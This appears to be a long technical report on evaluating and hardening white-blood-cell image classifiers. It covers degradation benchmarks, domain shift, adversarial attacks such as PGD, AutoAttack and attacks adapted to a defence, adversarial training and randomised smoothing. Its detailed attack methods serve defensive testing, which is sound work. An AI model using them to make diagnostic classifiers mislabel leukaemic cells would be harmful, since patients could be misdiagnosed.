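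When the team divided the pictures at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, all three networks identified more than 99% of the ALL cells. On collections not used in training, two of the networks identified none of the 130 ALL cells, and the third, CLIP, identified three. Accuracy was still between 91% and 96% because 3,294 of the 3,424 test pictures showed AML, so a classifier that labeled every picture "AML" would have scored 96.2%.

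Zamora and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to recognise the source of a picture instead of the disease. C-NMC cells have a black background, which the team had replaced with pieces of a real smear, and the networks may have learned to recognise the replacement. Splitting the two training collections by patient would probably not have revealed the problem either, because every ALL patient would still have come from C-NMC.

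A laboratory should therefore count how often each true class receives each label, and report the most dangerous confusions separately. For most laboratories, these are blasts and abnormal promyelocytes labelled as lymphocytes or monocytes, for the reasons in the table of consequences. The laboratory should also report how many patients with blasts would have been reported as having none, since errors can cluster in a few people.

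### How precise a recall figure is

Rare cells are the ones that matter most, and a test set usually contains few of them. For a recall R measured on n cells, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/n).

The test set of WBCBench 2026 contains 902 blasts and 48 promyelocytes. The competition published F1 by class, not recall, so suppose a classifier's recall is 0.87 for blasts and 0.50 for promyelocytes. The margin of error is about ±0.02 for blasts but ±0.14 for promyelocytes, so the true recall for promyelocytes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64.

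This formula treats cells as independent, but a classifier tends to get many of a patient's cells right or wrong together. A standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the average number of cells per patient and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results are within a patient. If the 902 blasts came from 30 patients and ρ were 0.1, the margin would almost double to ±0.04. For 48 promyelocytes from 12 patients, with the same ρ, it would grow to ±0.16.

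A laboratory can avoid guessing ρ by resampling its patients. It draws as many patients as the test set contains, at random and allowing repeats, and recalculates recall. It does this at least a thousand times. The margin is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results.

The formula also gives the number of cells a laboratory needs to test. Measuring a recall near 0.87 to within ±0.05 requires about 174 blasts, even if every cell is independent. Measuring a recall near 0.50 with the same precision requires 384 cells, and few laboratories could collect that many promyelocytes quickly. Even a classifier that found all 48 promyelocytes in a small sample might still miss up to about 6% of promyelocytes in the long run.

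Comparisons between steps can be more precise because the same cells appear in both. They can give evidence of a real difference even when the two margins of error overlap. For example, the margins overlap if a classifier finds 90 of 100 blasts in clean pictures and 80 in blurred ones. But if the blur made it miss 11 blasts it had found and find one it had missed, chance alone would produce a result this uneven less than 1% of the time, again assuming independent cells.

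### Ordinary degradation and WBCBench 2026

WBCBench 2026 is the most direct public evidence on how current white-cell classifiers handle degraded images. Tian and colleagues used 55,012 images from 493 patients, which five haematopathologists had sorted into 13 classes. They split the images by patient and set aside 148 patients, with 16,477 images, for the final test. They then artificially degraded most of the images at one of three severities and left the rest unchanged.

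| Severity | Share of training pictures | Share of test pictures | Faults per picture | Blur, if applied (σ, pixels) | Noise, if applied (standard deviation, brightness levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pristine | 30% | 35% | 0 | None | None |
| Mild | 41% | 45% | 1–3 | 0.2–1.0 | 2–8 |
| Moderate | 23% | 15% | 1–4 | 1.0–2.0 | 8–18 |
| Extreme | 6% | 5% | 3–5 | 2.0–3.0 | 18–25.5 |

The software chose each picture's faults at random from a list that also included cropping, motion blur, darkened corners, and changes in brightness and colour.

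Of the 241 teams that registered, 101 submitted valid results. The median macro-F1 was 0.656, well below the winner's 0.777 and only slightly above the 0.635 the organisers got with an ordinary ResNet-50. Seven teams scored above 0.70. The next table gives the F1 scores of the top ten teams for each class.

| Class | Test pictures | Average F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented neutrophil | 8,188 | 0.984 | 0.981–0.987 |
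| Basophil | 303 | 0.969 | 0.947–0.985 |
| Eosinophil | 492 | 0.968 | 0.949–0.979 |
| Lymphocyte | 4,269 | 0.960 | 0.953–0.964 |
| Monocyte | 1,508 | 0.923 | 0.902–0.936 |
| Blast | 902 | 0.871 | 0.843–0.892 |
| Myelocyte | 184 | 0.752 | 0.670–0.784 |
| Metamyelocyte | 175 | 0.637 | 0.566–0.701 |
| Variant lymphocyte | 253 | 0.625 | 0.570–0.673 |
| Prolymphocyte | 2 | 0.590 | 0–1.000 |
| Promyelocyte | 48 | 0.498 | 0.430–0.562 |
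| Band neutrophil | 138 | 0.423 | 0.319–0.465 |
| Plasma cell | 15 | 0.150 | 0–0.800 |

Tian and colleagues attribute the errors more to the rarity of some cell types and the resemblance between types than to degraded images, and the scores suggest that resemblance matters a great deal. Basophils were rarer than blasts but much easier to classify, presumably because their dark granules are distinctive. The tenth-placed team's results also suggest that resemblance matters. In *A Hierarchical Ensemble Inference Pipeline for Robust White Blood Cell Classification*, Dai, Ng and Chen (2026) had the software first decide whether a cell was myeloid, lymphoid or a blast, and then choose a type within that group. This raised a single model's macro-F1 from 0.596 to 0.676 without improving the images.

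But the competition results can't show that degradation has little effect on accuracy. The organisers did not publish separate scores for each severity, and only a fifth of the test pictures had moderate or extreme faults. A classifier that got every extreme picture wrong would lose at most five percentage points of accuracy. The teams had also trained their classifiers on the same kinds of fault in similar proportions, so the test did not measure accuracy on kinds of fault absent from training. The test also included no adversarial attacks.

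The ranking is fragile because macro-F1 gives two prolymphocytes (a rare type of immature lymphocyte) as much weight as 8,188 segmented neutrophils. Classifying those two pictures perfectly instead of missing both would add 0.077 to a team's score, more than the gap between first and seventh place. The winning team built a separate classifier for prolymphocytes. It also trained on its own guesses about the unlabelled test pictures, which a laboratory could not do before reporting a new patient's result.

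A laboratory running its own degradation test should therefore report results separately for each severity. It should also test each fault alone before combining them, to learn whether to clean the lens or replace the lamp. The WBCBench organisers left out file compression because they considered the results unrealistic, but a laboratory that compresses its pictures before classification should include it.

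Blur and noise that are both labelled "severe" may not degrade an image equally. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adjusting each fault until the degraded image reached a set value of SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Their five levels ranged from 0.90–0.98 for the mildest to 0.50–0.59 for the most severe. For blood cells, SSIM might understate the effect of a slight blur, which can erase a monocyte's fine granules while leaving most of the image unchanged.

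Cui and colleagues tested how 40 kinds of fault affect medical foundation models that answer questions about scans, write captions or outline structures. They did not test cell classification or deliberate attacks. Nine of the 15 faults that most damaged outlining were specific to medical imaging, such as motion artefacts in retinal scans, so a general-purpose list of blurs and noises would have missed many of the worst ones. For stained slides, they varied the stain. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* describes MedMNIST-C, a 2024 benchmark that applies realistic noise, blur, contrast changes and compression to small medical images like those in BloodMNIST.

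How a developer adapts a foundation model can also affect the result. Cui and colleagues found that outlining was nearly twice as sensitive to faults with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights, as it was after retraining the whole model. However, Dai and colleagues found that one large network had almost the same macro-F1 on WBCBench after full retraining (0.679) as with LoRA (0.676 to 0.678). A laboratory can't assume that either finding applies to its own classifier, so it should test the exact version it plans to use.

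At the extreme settings, a picture may be too degraded for anyone to identify the cell. Staff could find where this begins by relabeling a sample of degraded pictures without seeing the originals. Beyond that point, the classifier should send the cell to a person, and any label it gives instead should not count as a success, even if it is correct.

### Pictures from another laboratory

Testing a classifier on pictures with artificial faults does not replace testing it on pictures from other laboratories. An older experiment shows that a classifier can do well on one laboratory's pictures and poorly on another's. In *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift*, Tsutsui, Su and Wen (2023) trained two standard networks on 10,175 pictures from Raabin-WBC. On new pictures from the same microscope, ResNet-50 was 98.5% accurate and VGG16, an older design, was 98.8% accurate.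 On 257 pictures from LISC, which differ in stain and equipment, VGG16 fell to 74.4% and ResNet-50 to 23.1%, barely better than guessing among five classes.

The team traced the collapse to batch normalisation, a step in ResNet that rescales the network's internal values using averages learned during training. When a different stain changes those values, the learned averages no longer fit. Adding batch normalisation to VGG16 cut its accuracy on LISC to 33.7%. Replacing it in ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which calculates new averages for each image, raised accuracy to 73.1%.

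Performance again varied widely between cell types, which the average did not show. One repaired ResNet-50 classified every neutrophil in LISC correctly but only 31% of the basophils, which it often labelled as eosinophils or monocytes. Tsutsui and colleagues trained each network ten times and reported a margin of ±2.7 points for VGG16's 74.4%. That margin covers only the randomness of training, and sampling error adds a margin of about ±5 points because there were just 257 test pictures.

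These networks are old, and the team deliberately didn't vary the colours of the training pictures, although doing so is a common way to prepare a network for new stains. Newer networks pretrained on blood cells can do much better on an easier task. Zamora and colleagues also trained classifiers on four collections to separate leukaemic from healthy cells, and tested them on 260 pictures from a fifth. The best one, built on DinoBloom, was 94.2% accurate. But the same DinoBloom network failed completely at distinguishing ALL from AML on unfamiliar collections.

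Ideally, the outside pictures come from several laboratories, each supplying every important cell type. If one hospital supplies all the blasts and another all the normal cells, a classifier can score well by using the same shortcut that the ALL and AML classifiers learned. Photographing some of the same slides on two instruments is especially useful because any change in the classifier's labels must come from the imaging, not the patients.

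### Running the standard attacks

An attack test usually starts with PGD. The threat statement for a hospital laboratory uses a budget of 4/255, but the test should also include 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The skin classifier that Ma and colleagues attacked had almost no accuracy left at 1/255. Testing it only at 4/255 would have shown that it failed, but not that it also failed at a quarter of that budget.

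A single run of PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the error, even though a successful perturbation exists elsewhere within the budget, so the tester should restart the attack from several random points. If any restart produces a wrong label, the image counts as misclassified.

WBCBench images are 368 pixels wide, and many networks shrink their input to 224. An attacker who can change files has to perturb the image before it is shrunk, so the tester should do the same and account for the shrinking when computing the perturbation. The tester should then round the result to whole brightness levels, as an ordinary image file would, and check that the classifier still mislabels it.

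A test of a white-cell classifier needs targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label, as well as attacks that aim for any wrong label. Trying to make the classifier label every blast "lymphocyte" and every abnormal promyelocyte "monocyte" measures the danger to a patient more directly than a drop in overall accuracy does.

PGD can make a fragile classifier look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. The first is the fixed step size, which someone has to choose and can easily choose badly. The second is the usual measure of error, L = −log p_y. Its gradient is

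∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i,

where z_y is the raw score for the correct class y and the sum runs over the other classes. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, then 1 − p_y and every p_i are almost zero. The computer may round the whole gradient to zero, and the attack then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000 would not change any of its labels, but it could stop PGD from working.

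AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid these problems, combines four attacks:

- The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best perturbation found so far.
- The second uses the same method with a different measure of error and aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
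- The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it still works when the gradient is useless.

The basic form of the second attack's error measure is

−(z_y − z_other) / (z_first − z_third),

where z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Because it is a ratio, multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. The targeted version also uses the fourth-highest score, so it needs at least four classes. It therefore can't be used on a two-class C-NMC classifier without changes, and a five-class classifier has only four wrong classes to target.

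Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Their comparisons suggest that the error measure accounts for more of the improvement than the step size. Across 43 models, changing the error measure in the best standard PGD lowered average accuracy under attack from 54.8% to 50.5%, and choosing the step size automatically lowered it further to 48.5%.

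*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard with AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard also gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, since AutoAttack does not always find the worst case. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, present it as a minimum test. Researchers still use it, as Mouton and colleagues did in their 2026 study.

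If no attack succeeds, the full set can take 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries per image. A laboratory with limited computing power could run the attacks on all its images of rare cells and a random sample of its images of common ones.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that testers combining attacks count a picture as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures correctly, but one attack changes its labels for pictures 1 to 50 and another changes them for pictures 41 to 90. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the classifier labels only 10 pictures correctly under both, so robust accuracy is 10%.

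### Signs of a misleadingly weak attack

High accuracy under attack can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is not working properly. Suppose accuracy is 82% at a budget of 1/255, 81% at 8/255 and 79% at 64/255. At the last budget, the attacker can change each pixel value by about a quarter of the full range, which is enough to drastically alter the colours of the nucleus and granules. If accuracy is still 79%, the attack has almost certainly missed perturbations that exist.

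*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists patterns to expect from a sound attack. Results that depart from these patterns help locate the fault.

| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows | The attack is stuck or its gradient is useless | AutoAttack and more restarts |
| Accuracy stays high with no limit on the changes | There is an error in the attack or its code | Check the attack on an undefended classifier |
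| FGSM, with one step, does more damage than PGD | PGD's step size is wrong or the gradient is misleading | An automatic step size |
| An attack without gradients does more damage than PGD | The classifier hides or distorts its gradient | Square Attack and an adapted attack |
| Accuracy is still falling after the last step | The attack stopped too soon | More steps |

The check with unlimited changes works because an attacker with a budget of 128/255 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every picture the same label, so it can be right about at most one class.

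A gradient can be useless even if nobody tried to cheat. Rounding inside the software can remove it, and so can a processing step whose output changes in jumps. If the classifier makes random changes to each picture, its gradient will differ from one run to the next. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) introduced six automatic indicators that detect such problems while an attack is running, along with a procedure for fixing them. These are useful to a laboratory because few haematology staff will have debugged an attack before.

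### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adapted attack uses knowledge of a particular classifier's defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences published at leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the researchers who proposed them had tried to test them with adapted attacks. The new attacks still defeated each defence or substantially reduced its accuracy, and they were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

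The failures were mostly in how the defences had been tested. Some authors had reused an attack designed for another defence, and others had attacked only part of their own system. This matters for white-cell software because it often includes processing steps before or after the network. In WBCBench, the second-placed team ran its pictures through a network that removes noise, and the sixth-placed team standardised the stain colours and averaged its predictions over eight altered copies of each picture. The teams added these steps to handle ordinary image degradation, but an attack that ignored them could fail even if the system was vulnerable.

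The attack should include the noise remover in its gradient calculation if it can. If it can't, Tramèr and colleagues describe a method that runs the picture through the noise remover to compute the label, but computes the gradient as if the noise remover did nothing. This often works because the cleaned picture closely resembles the original. If a step changes the picture randomly, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

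Testing a detector that looks for unusual internal values requires a different attack, which perturbs an image of a blast until the classifier's internal values match those for a real lymphocyte. This may deceive the classifier and the detector at once. A test should therefore count an attack as successful only if the image receives the wrong label and escapes detection.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate the work of tailoring attacks to each defence, because no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences. So although AutoAttack can reveal that a defence is weak, a defence that scores well may still fail against a different attack.

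### Attacks on blood cell pictures so far

Few people have tested blood-cell classifiers against even the standard attacks. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, published in April 2026, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested four compact networks on BloodMNIST. They trained each from scratch on 50 images per class and repeated this five times. They averaged macro-F1 over ordinary degradations (noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, compression and missing patches, each at three severities) and, separately, over attacks with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

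| Network | Clean | Ordinary degradation | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.634 | 0.596 | 0.134 | 0.108 |
| ZACH-ViT | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| Minimal-ViT | 0.502 | 0.465 | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| ABMIL | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.110 | 0.102 |

The network that scored best on clean pictures lost 0.038 of its score under ordinary degradation but 0.526 under PGD. Its PGD score of 0.108 is no better than random guessing, which would give at most about 0.125 with eight classes. A classifier can therefore pass a degradation test and still fail completely under attack.

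The ranking changed under attack, and Minimal-ViT did best. ABMIL kept the largest share of its clean score, 44% under PGD compared with 17% for TransMIL, but only because its clean score was so low. Reporting the share retained would therefore make the worst classifier look the most robust.

These results show the direction of the effect, not how a commercial product would perform. Each network had fewer than a million parameters and was mediocre even on clean images. Averaging over four perturbation budgets also hides the point at which each network failed. However, PGD took only ten steps, and the paper mentions neither restarts nor AutoAttack, so a stronger attack might have lowered the scores further. Researchers studying defences have also attacked classifiers of leukaemic cells from the C-NMC dataset.

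A limited search found no published attack test of a commercial digital morphology analyser, though such tests may exist in sources the search did not cover or in manufacturers' private files. A laboratory would struggle to run a full test because PGD and most of AutoAttack need the classifier's internal parameters. It could ask the manufacturer for results at stated budgets, including the number of steps and restarts. If the software accepts external image files, the laboratory could also try a transfer attack, and Square Attack if the software displays its probabilities. A failed transfer attack would be weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute network may have been a poor match for the classifier.

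### Giving the test to an AI agent

Most hospital laboratories have nobody who can program these attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, could carry out a security audit. Each agent received a clinical prediction model, patient data and written step-by-step descriptions of four tests, but no working code. One test was a version of FGSM. The others measured calibration and distance from the decision boundary, and checked whether the model revealed who was in its training data.

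Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11. In five of its failed runs it stopped before writing a report, and in another it measured all four components correctly but combined them into a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. Claude took about 25 minutes for all six versions of the task.

Those models used tables of numbers, not pictures, and were much simpler than a white-cell network. Eniolade acknowledges that the task would need changes to work for deep networks. The audit also illustrates the problem of weak attacks. Two models trained to resist FGSM scored perfectly on that test, but the attack had estimated their gradients from a simpler substitute. The audit could not determine whether the models were robust or the substitute had pointed the attack in useless directions.

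An agent can therefore do much of a laboratory's programming, but it may carry out a badly chosen attack as faithfully as a good one. The agents in this study did not have to design an attack around an unfamiliar defence, so the results do not contradict the view of Tramèr and colleagues that such work needs human judgement. Someone still has to choose the attacks and check whether accuracy falls as the budget grows.

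## Training a classifier to resist perturbations

When a classifier fails one of these tests, its developer can retrain it on the kind of image that caused the failure. A laboratory that has bought a closed instrument can't do this itself, but it can ask the manufacturer how it trained the classifier and how much accuracy the classifier lost on rare cell types as a result. The training method matters because a network trained to resist computed perturbations may still fail on a new stain.

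### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures:

min_θ E[ L(θ; x, y) ],

where E denotes the average over pictures x with labels y. Adversarial training replaces each picture with the most damaging version that the budget allows:

min_θ E[ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ].

The maximum is the attacker's task, which is to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The minimum is the developer's task, which is to find parameters that keep the loss low even then. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Training repeats these steps:

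1. Take a small batch of labelled pictures.
2. Run PGD on each one against the network in its current state.
3. Keep the original labels, so that a perturbed blast still counts as a blast.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures.
5. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the network has changed.

Without fresh perturbations, the network would only learn to resist attacks on an earlier version of itself. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, generated these perturbations with ten PGD steps per image, which makes each round of training roughly ten times as slow.

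Han and colleagues also show what the maximum does to the network. For a small budget, the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x, y) + ε · Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|,

plus a smaller term for curvature. The sum adds up how steeply the loss rises with each pixel value, so adversarial training penalises a steep loss. Training with this penalty favours a classifier that drops the many weights on faint patterns and keeps those on strong ones, such as a lobed nucleus. But some of the faint patterns helped it classify clean pictures, which is why Mouton and colleagues found that giving them up cost 2 to 12 percentage points.

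### Penalising a change of answer

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

min_θ E[ L(θ; x, y) + β · max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ].

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean picture and p(x + δ) is the list for the perturbed one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two lists are:

KL = Σ_k p_k(x) · log( p_k(x) / p_k(x + δ) ).

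It is zero when they are identical. The developer chooses the weight β, and a larger β makes the classifier more stable but less accurate on unperturbed images.

Suppose the network gives a blast a probability of 0.9 for "blast" and 0.1 for "lymphocyte", and the worst perturbation makes both 0.5. The ordinary loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11, and the divergence is 0.37. With β = 1, the total loss is 0.47. With β = 6, it is 2.31, and nearly all of it comes from the divergence.

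The second term does not contain the correct label y. If the network confidently classifies an abnormal promyelocyte as a monocyte both before and after the perturbation, that term is zero, and only the first term penalizes the mistake. A large β could therefore produce a classifier that consistently misclassifies a rare cell type. A developer should try several values of β and compare recall for each cell type, since an average would hide these errors.

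Neither method is designed for ordinary changes to the image. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Adversarial training gave the best accuracy under PGD attacks on the X-rays and ultrasound. But on X-rays and ultrasound with altered contrast, the adversarially trained networks' predicted probabilities were much less reliable.

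The team's own method trains on perturbed images and penalises the classifier for responding differently to the clean, perturbed and contrast-altered versions of each image. On X-rays, it came within 3 to 5 percentage points of adversarial training under strong attacks and handled altered contrast much better. On ultrasound, it lost some accuracy on clean images. The test used the same kind of contrast changes as training, so the result does not show how the method would handle an unfamiliar fault. PGD was the only attack the team tested.

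### The cost for small datasets and rare classes

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and white blood cell datasets contain few examples of the most important cells. Han and colleagues found that adversarial training clearly lowered AUROC on 3,081 knee MRI slices and on 6,691 CT image patches from lung cancer scans. AUROC fell less on 191,027 chest X-rays.

Han and colleagues reduced it further by changing batch normalisation, the same step that made ResNet-50 fail on a new stain. Clean and perturbed images produce different internal values, and a single set of learned averages fits neither well. They kept a separate set for each kind of image and shared the network's other parameters between the two. With this change, they found no significant difference in AUROC from ordinary training.

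However, clean accuracy came from one set of averages and robustness from the other. The loss around a picture changed dramatically when the team switched between the two sets. In routine use, nobody knows which pictures an attacker has altered, so a laboratory would have to choose one set in advance, and a white-box attacker would target it. The team found no loss of accuracy, but this does not mean that a single setting is both accurate and robust.

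The adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one on pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the X-rays. Han and colleagues suggest there were too few cases. Promyelocytes made up only 0.3% of the WBCBench test pictures, so the problem could well be worse for them. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) also describes an imbalance between classes as a known effect of adversarial training.

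Adversarial training with two sets of averages also produced more useful maps of the pixels that most affected a network's loss. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On X-rays, the mean rating was 2.69, compared with 0.57 for ordinary training. A similar map for a blood cell might show whether a classifier relies on the nucleus or on the background, but the study did not include blood cells.

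### Adversarial training on leukaemic cells

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Learning Under Hybrid Perturbations for Robust Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Classification*, applied these ideas to the two-class C-NMC images. They first trained five standard convolutional networks. The best, EfficientNet-B3, was 84.5% accurate on clean images.

They then altered the pixels with PGD and rotated and shifted each picture. To find the most damaging angle and shift, they used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the settings already tried and uses it to choose the next one. This method changed more of the network's answers than a search over a fixed grid. The mildest of their six test levels combined a pixel budget of 1/255 with 30° of rotation and a shift of 2 pixels. The most severe combined 6/255 with 180° and 12 pixels, and it reduced the ordinary network's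 accuracy from 84.5% to 48.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Networks trained only on pixel changes, or only on rotation and shift, lost accuracy more slowly, but many of their predictions still changed. The network trained on both kinds of change stayed fairly stable across all six levels.

The team also normalised clean and perturbed pictures separately. As published, the layer that does this adds the results for the clean and perturbed versions of the same cell picture. A laboratory has only one version of each picture, and Chen and colleagues do not explain what the layer would do in that case.

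They reported the following accuracies with and without separate normalisation.

| Perturbations used in training | Ordinary normalisation | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Rotation and shift | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Both | 75.4% | 77.6% |

Chen and colleagues do not state whether these pictures were clean or perturbed. They were probably clean, because the paper presents the figures as evidence that separate normalisation reduces the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. If so, the full method scored about seven percentage points lower than the ordinary network's 84.5%, and training on pixel changes alone scored at least 14 points lower. The paper describes the results as higher than the baseline, but on clean pictures that is true only if the baseline is the same network without separate normalisation.

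If F1 refers to the malignant class, the published accuracy, precision and F1 together determine what share of the test cells was malignant. For the networks trained on one kind of change, that share is about 65%, so an accuracy of 68.4% is barely better than calling every cell malignant. For the networks trained on both kinds, the share is 54% to 57%, so those figures may come from different pictures or contain an error.

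The fall to 48.3% is also difficult to interpret. A rotation of 180° is large, but it should not affect the classification, because cells lie on the film at every angle. Developers usually train a network to handle this by rotating the training images at random. Chen and colleagues compared their method with a network trained only on unaltered images, so much of the fall may reflect the lack of this routine step. The pixel changes also increased along with the rotation, and the 48.3% figure does not separate the effects of the two.

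The pixel attack was also fairly weak. The team reports training with six PGD steps of 1/255, which reach the 6/255 budget only if every step goes in the same direction. They did not use AutoAttack. The study is good evidence that combined changes can make an ordinary leukaemia classifier fail, but weak evidence that the defended one would withstand a determined attacker.

### Starting from a network that repairs pictures

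Abd El-Aziz, El-Khoribi and Khalifa (2024), in *RDMAA*, tried a different defence on 3,256 blood smear images from 89 patients in Tehran. The classifier had to label each image as benign or as one of three subtypes of malignant lymphoblast. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, to rebuild clean images from perturbed ones. They then used the compressing half as the starting point for the classifier, hoping it had learned to ignore the perturbations.

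| Test pictures | No defence | Adversarial training | RDMAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | Not reported | 90% |
| FGSM | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| PGD | 36% or 47% | 68% | 87% |

The team reports two different figures for the undefended classifier under PGD. More importantly, PGD ran for only three steps, with a budget of about 1.3 brightness levels. The attack images also appear to have been generated using the undefended network. If so, the defended classifier faced only a transfer attack, and the result shows only that perturbations designed for one network did not work well on another. A fair test would compute new perturbations on the finished RDMAA classifier.

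The team also appears to have split the images at random rather than by patient, which may have inflated all the scores. They don't report recall for individual cell types, so recall for one type could have fallen even though the overall score on clean images rose by four points.

### A guarantee from random noise

Every defence so far might fail against a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against changes up to a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for normally distributed noise.

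1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise to each pixel value. The standard deviation of the noise is σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, preferably one trained on noisy pictures.
3. Give the cell the label that most copies received.
4. Calculate a cautious lower limit, p, for the probability that a noisy copy receives this label.
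5. If p is above one half, calculate the guaranteed radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that a change of Euclidean length d (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) lowers the winning label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at most. For any network and any attack, the share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R.

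With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 produces a change of length

√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.52.

Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of length 0.58 changes each value by less than 0.4 of a brightness level, so the guarantee does not cover even the smallest standard pixel budget. The guarantee would cover a change of 4/255 only within a patch of about 21 by 21 pixels. The smoothed classifier might still resist larger changes, but this is not guaranteed.

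Making more copies increases the certified radius very little. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95. A guarantee against changes of up to 4/255 in every value requires a radius of 6.1. At this noise level, that would take more than 10^100 copies of each cell picture, all with the same label.

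More noise gives a larger radius but destroys detail. A σ of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, two and a half times the strongest noise in WBCBench's "extreme" setting. Noise this strong would probably hide the fine granules that help to identify monocytes and promyelocytes. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Cohen and colleagues did not test medical images or report accuracy by class. They point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise, but the length of a 1/255 change also grows with picture size, so larger pictures do not close the gap between the radius and that length.

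Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the team's hardware. At that rate, a 200-cell count would take about six hours. Labelling a picture without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because no label was far enough ahead.

### Preparing for blur, new stains and other laboratories

For most laboratories, preparing a classifier for ordinary faults is more urgent. The simplest method is augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, such as blurring, brightening or shifting the colours, while keeping their labels. The teams in WBCBench did this, and it suits faults that a developer can predict.

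Augmentation barely slows training, but it can reduce accuracy on particular cell types. A network trained on blurred monocytes may learn to ignore granules, which it needs to recognise monocytes in sharp images. Large colour changes may make it ignore the orange colour of eosinophils. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* describes the effects of augmentation as highly class-dependent. It also cites a case in which random colour changes made a classifier more robust to changes in colour and brightness but less robust to changes in an object's pose.

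Stain normalisation changes the pictures to suit the classifier. In a simple version, the software adjusts each colour channel so that its average and spread match those of a reference slide:

new value = (old value − slide average) × (reference spread / slide spread) + reference average.

If a stain makes every picture on a slide 15 levels too blue, matching the slide's average color to that of a normal slide removes the excess. But it can also remove color differences that come from the patient. A smear full of blasts is bluer than a normal one, so matching the averages would make the blasts look paler. Taking the averages from only the red cells or the background should reduce this risk.

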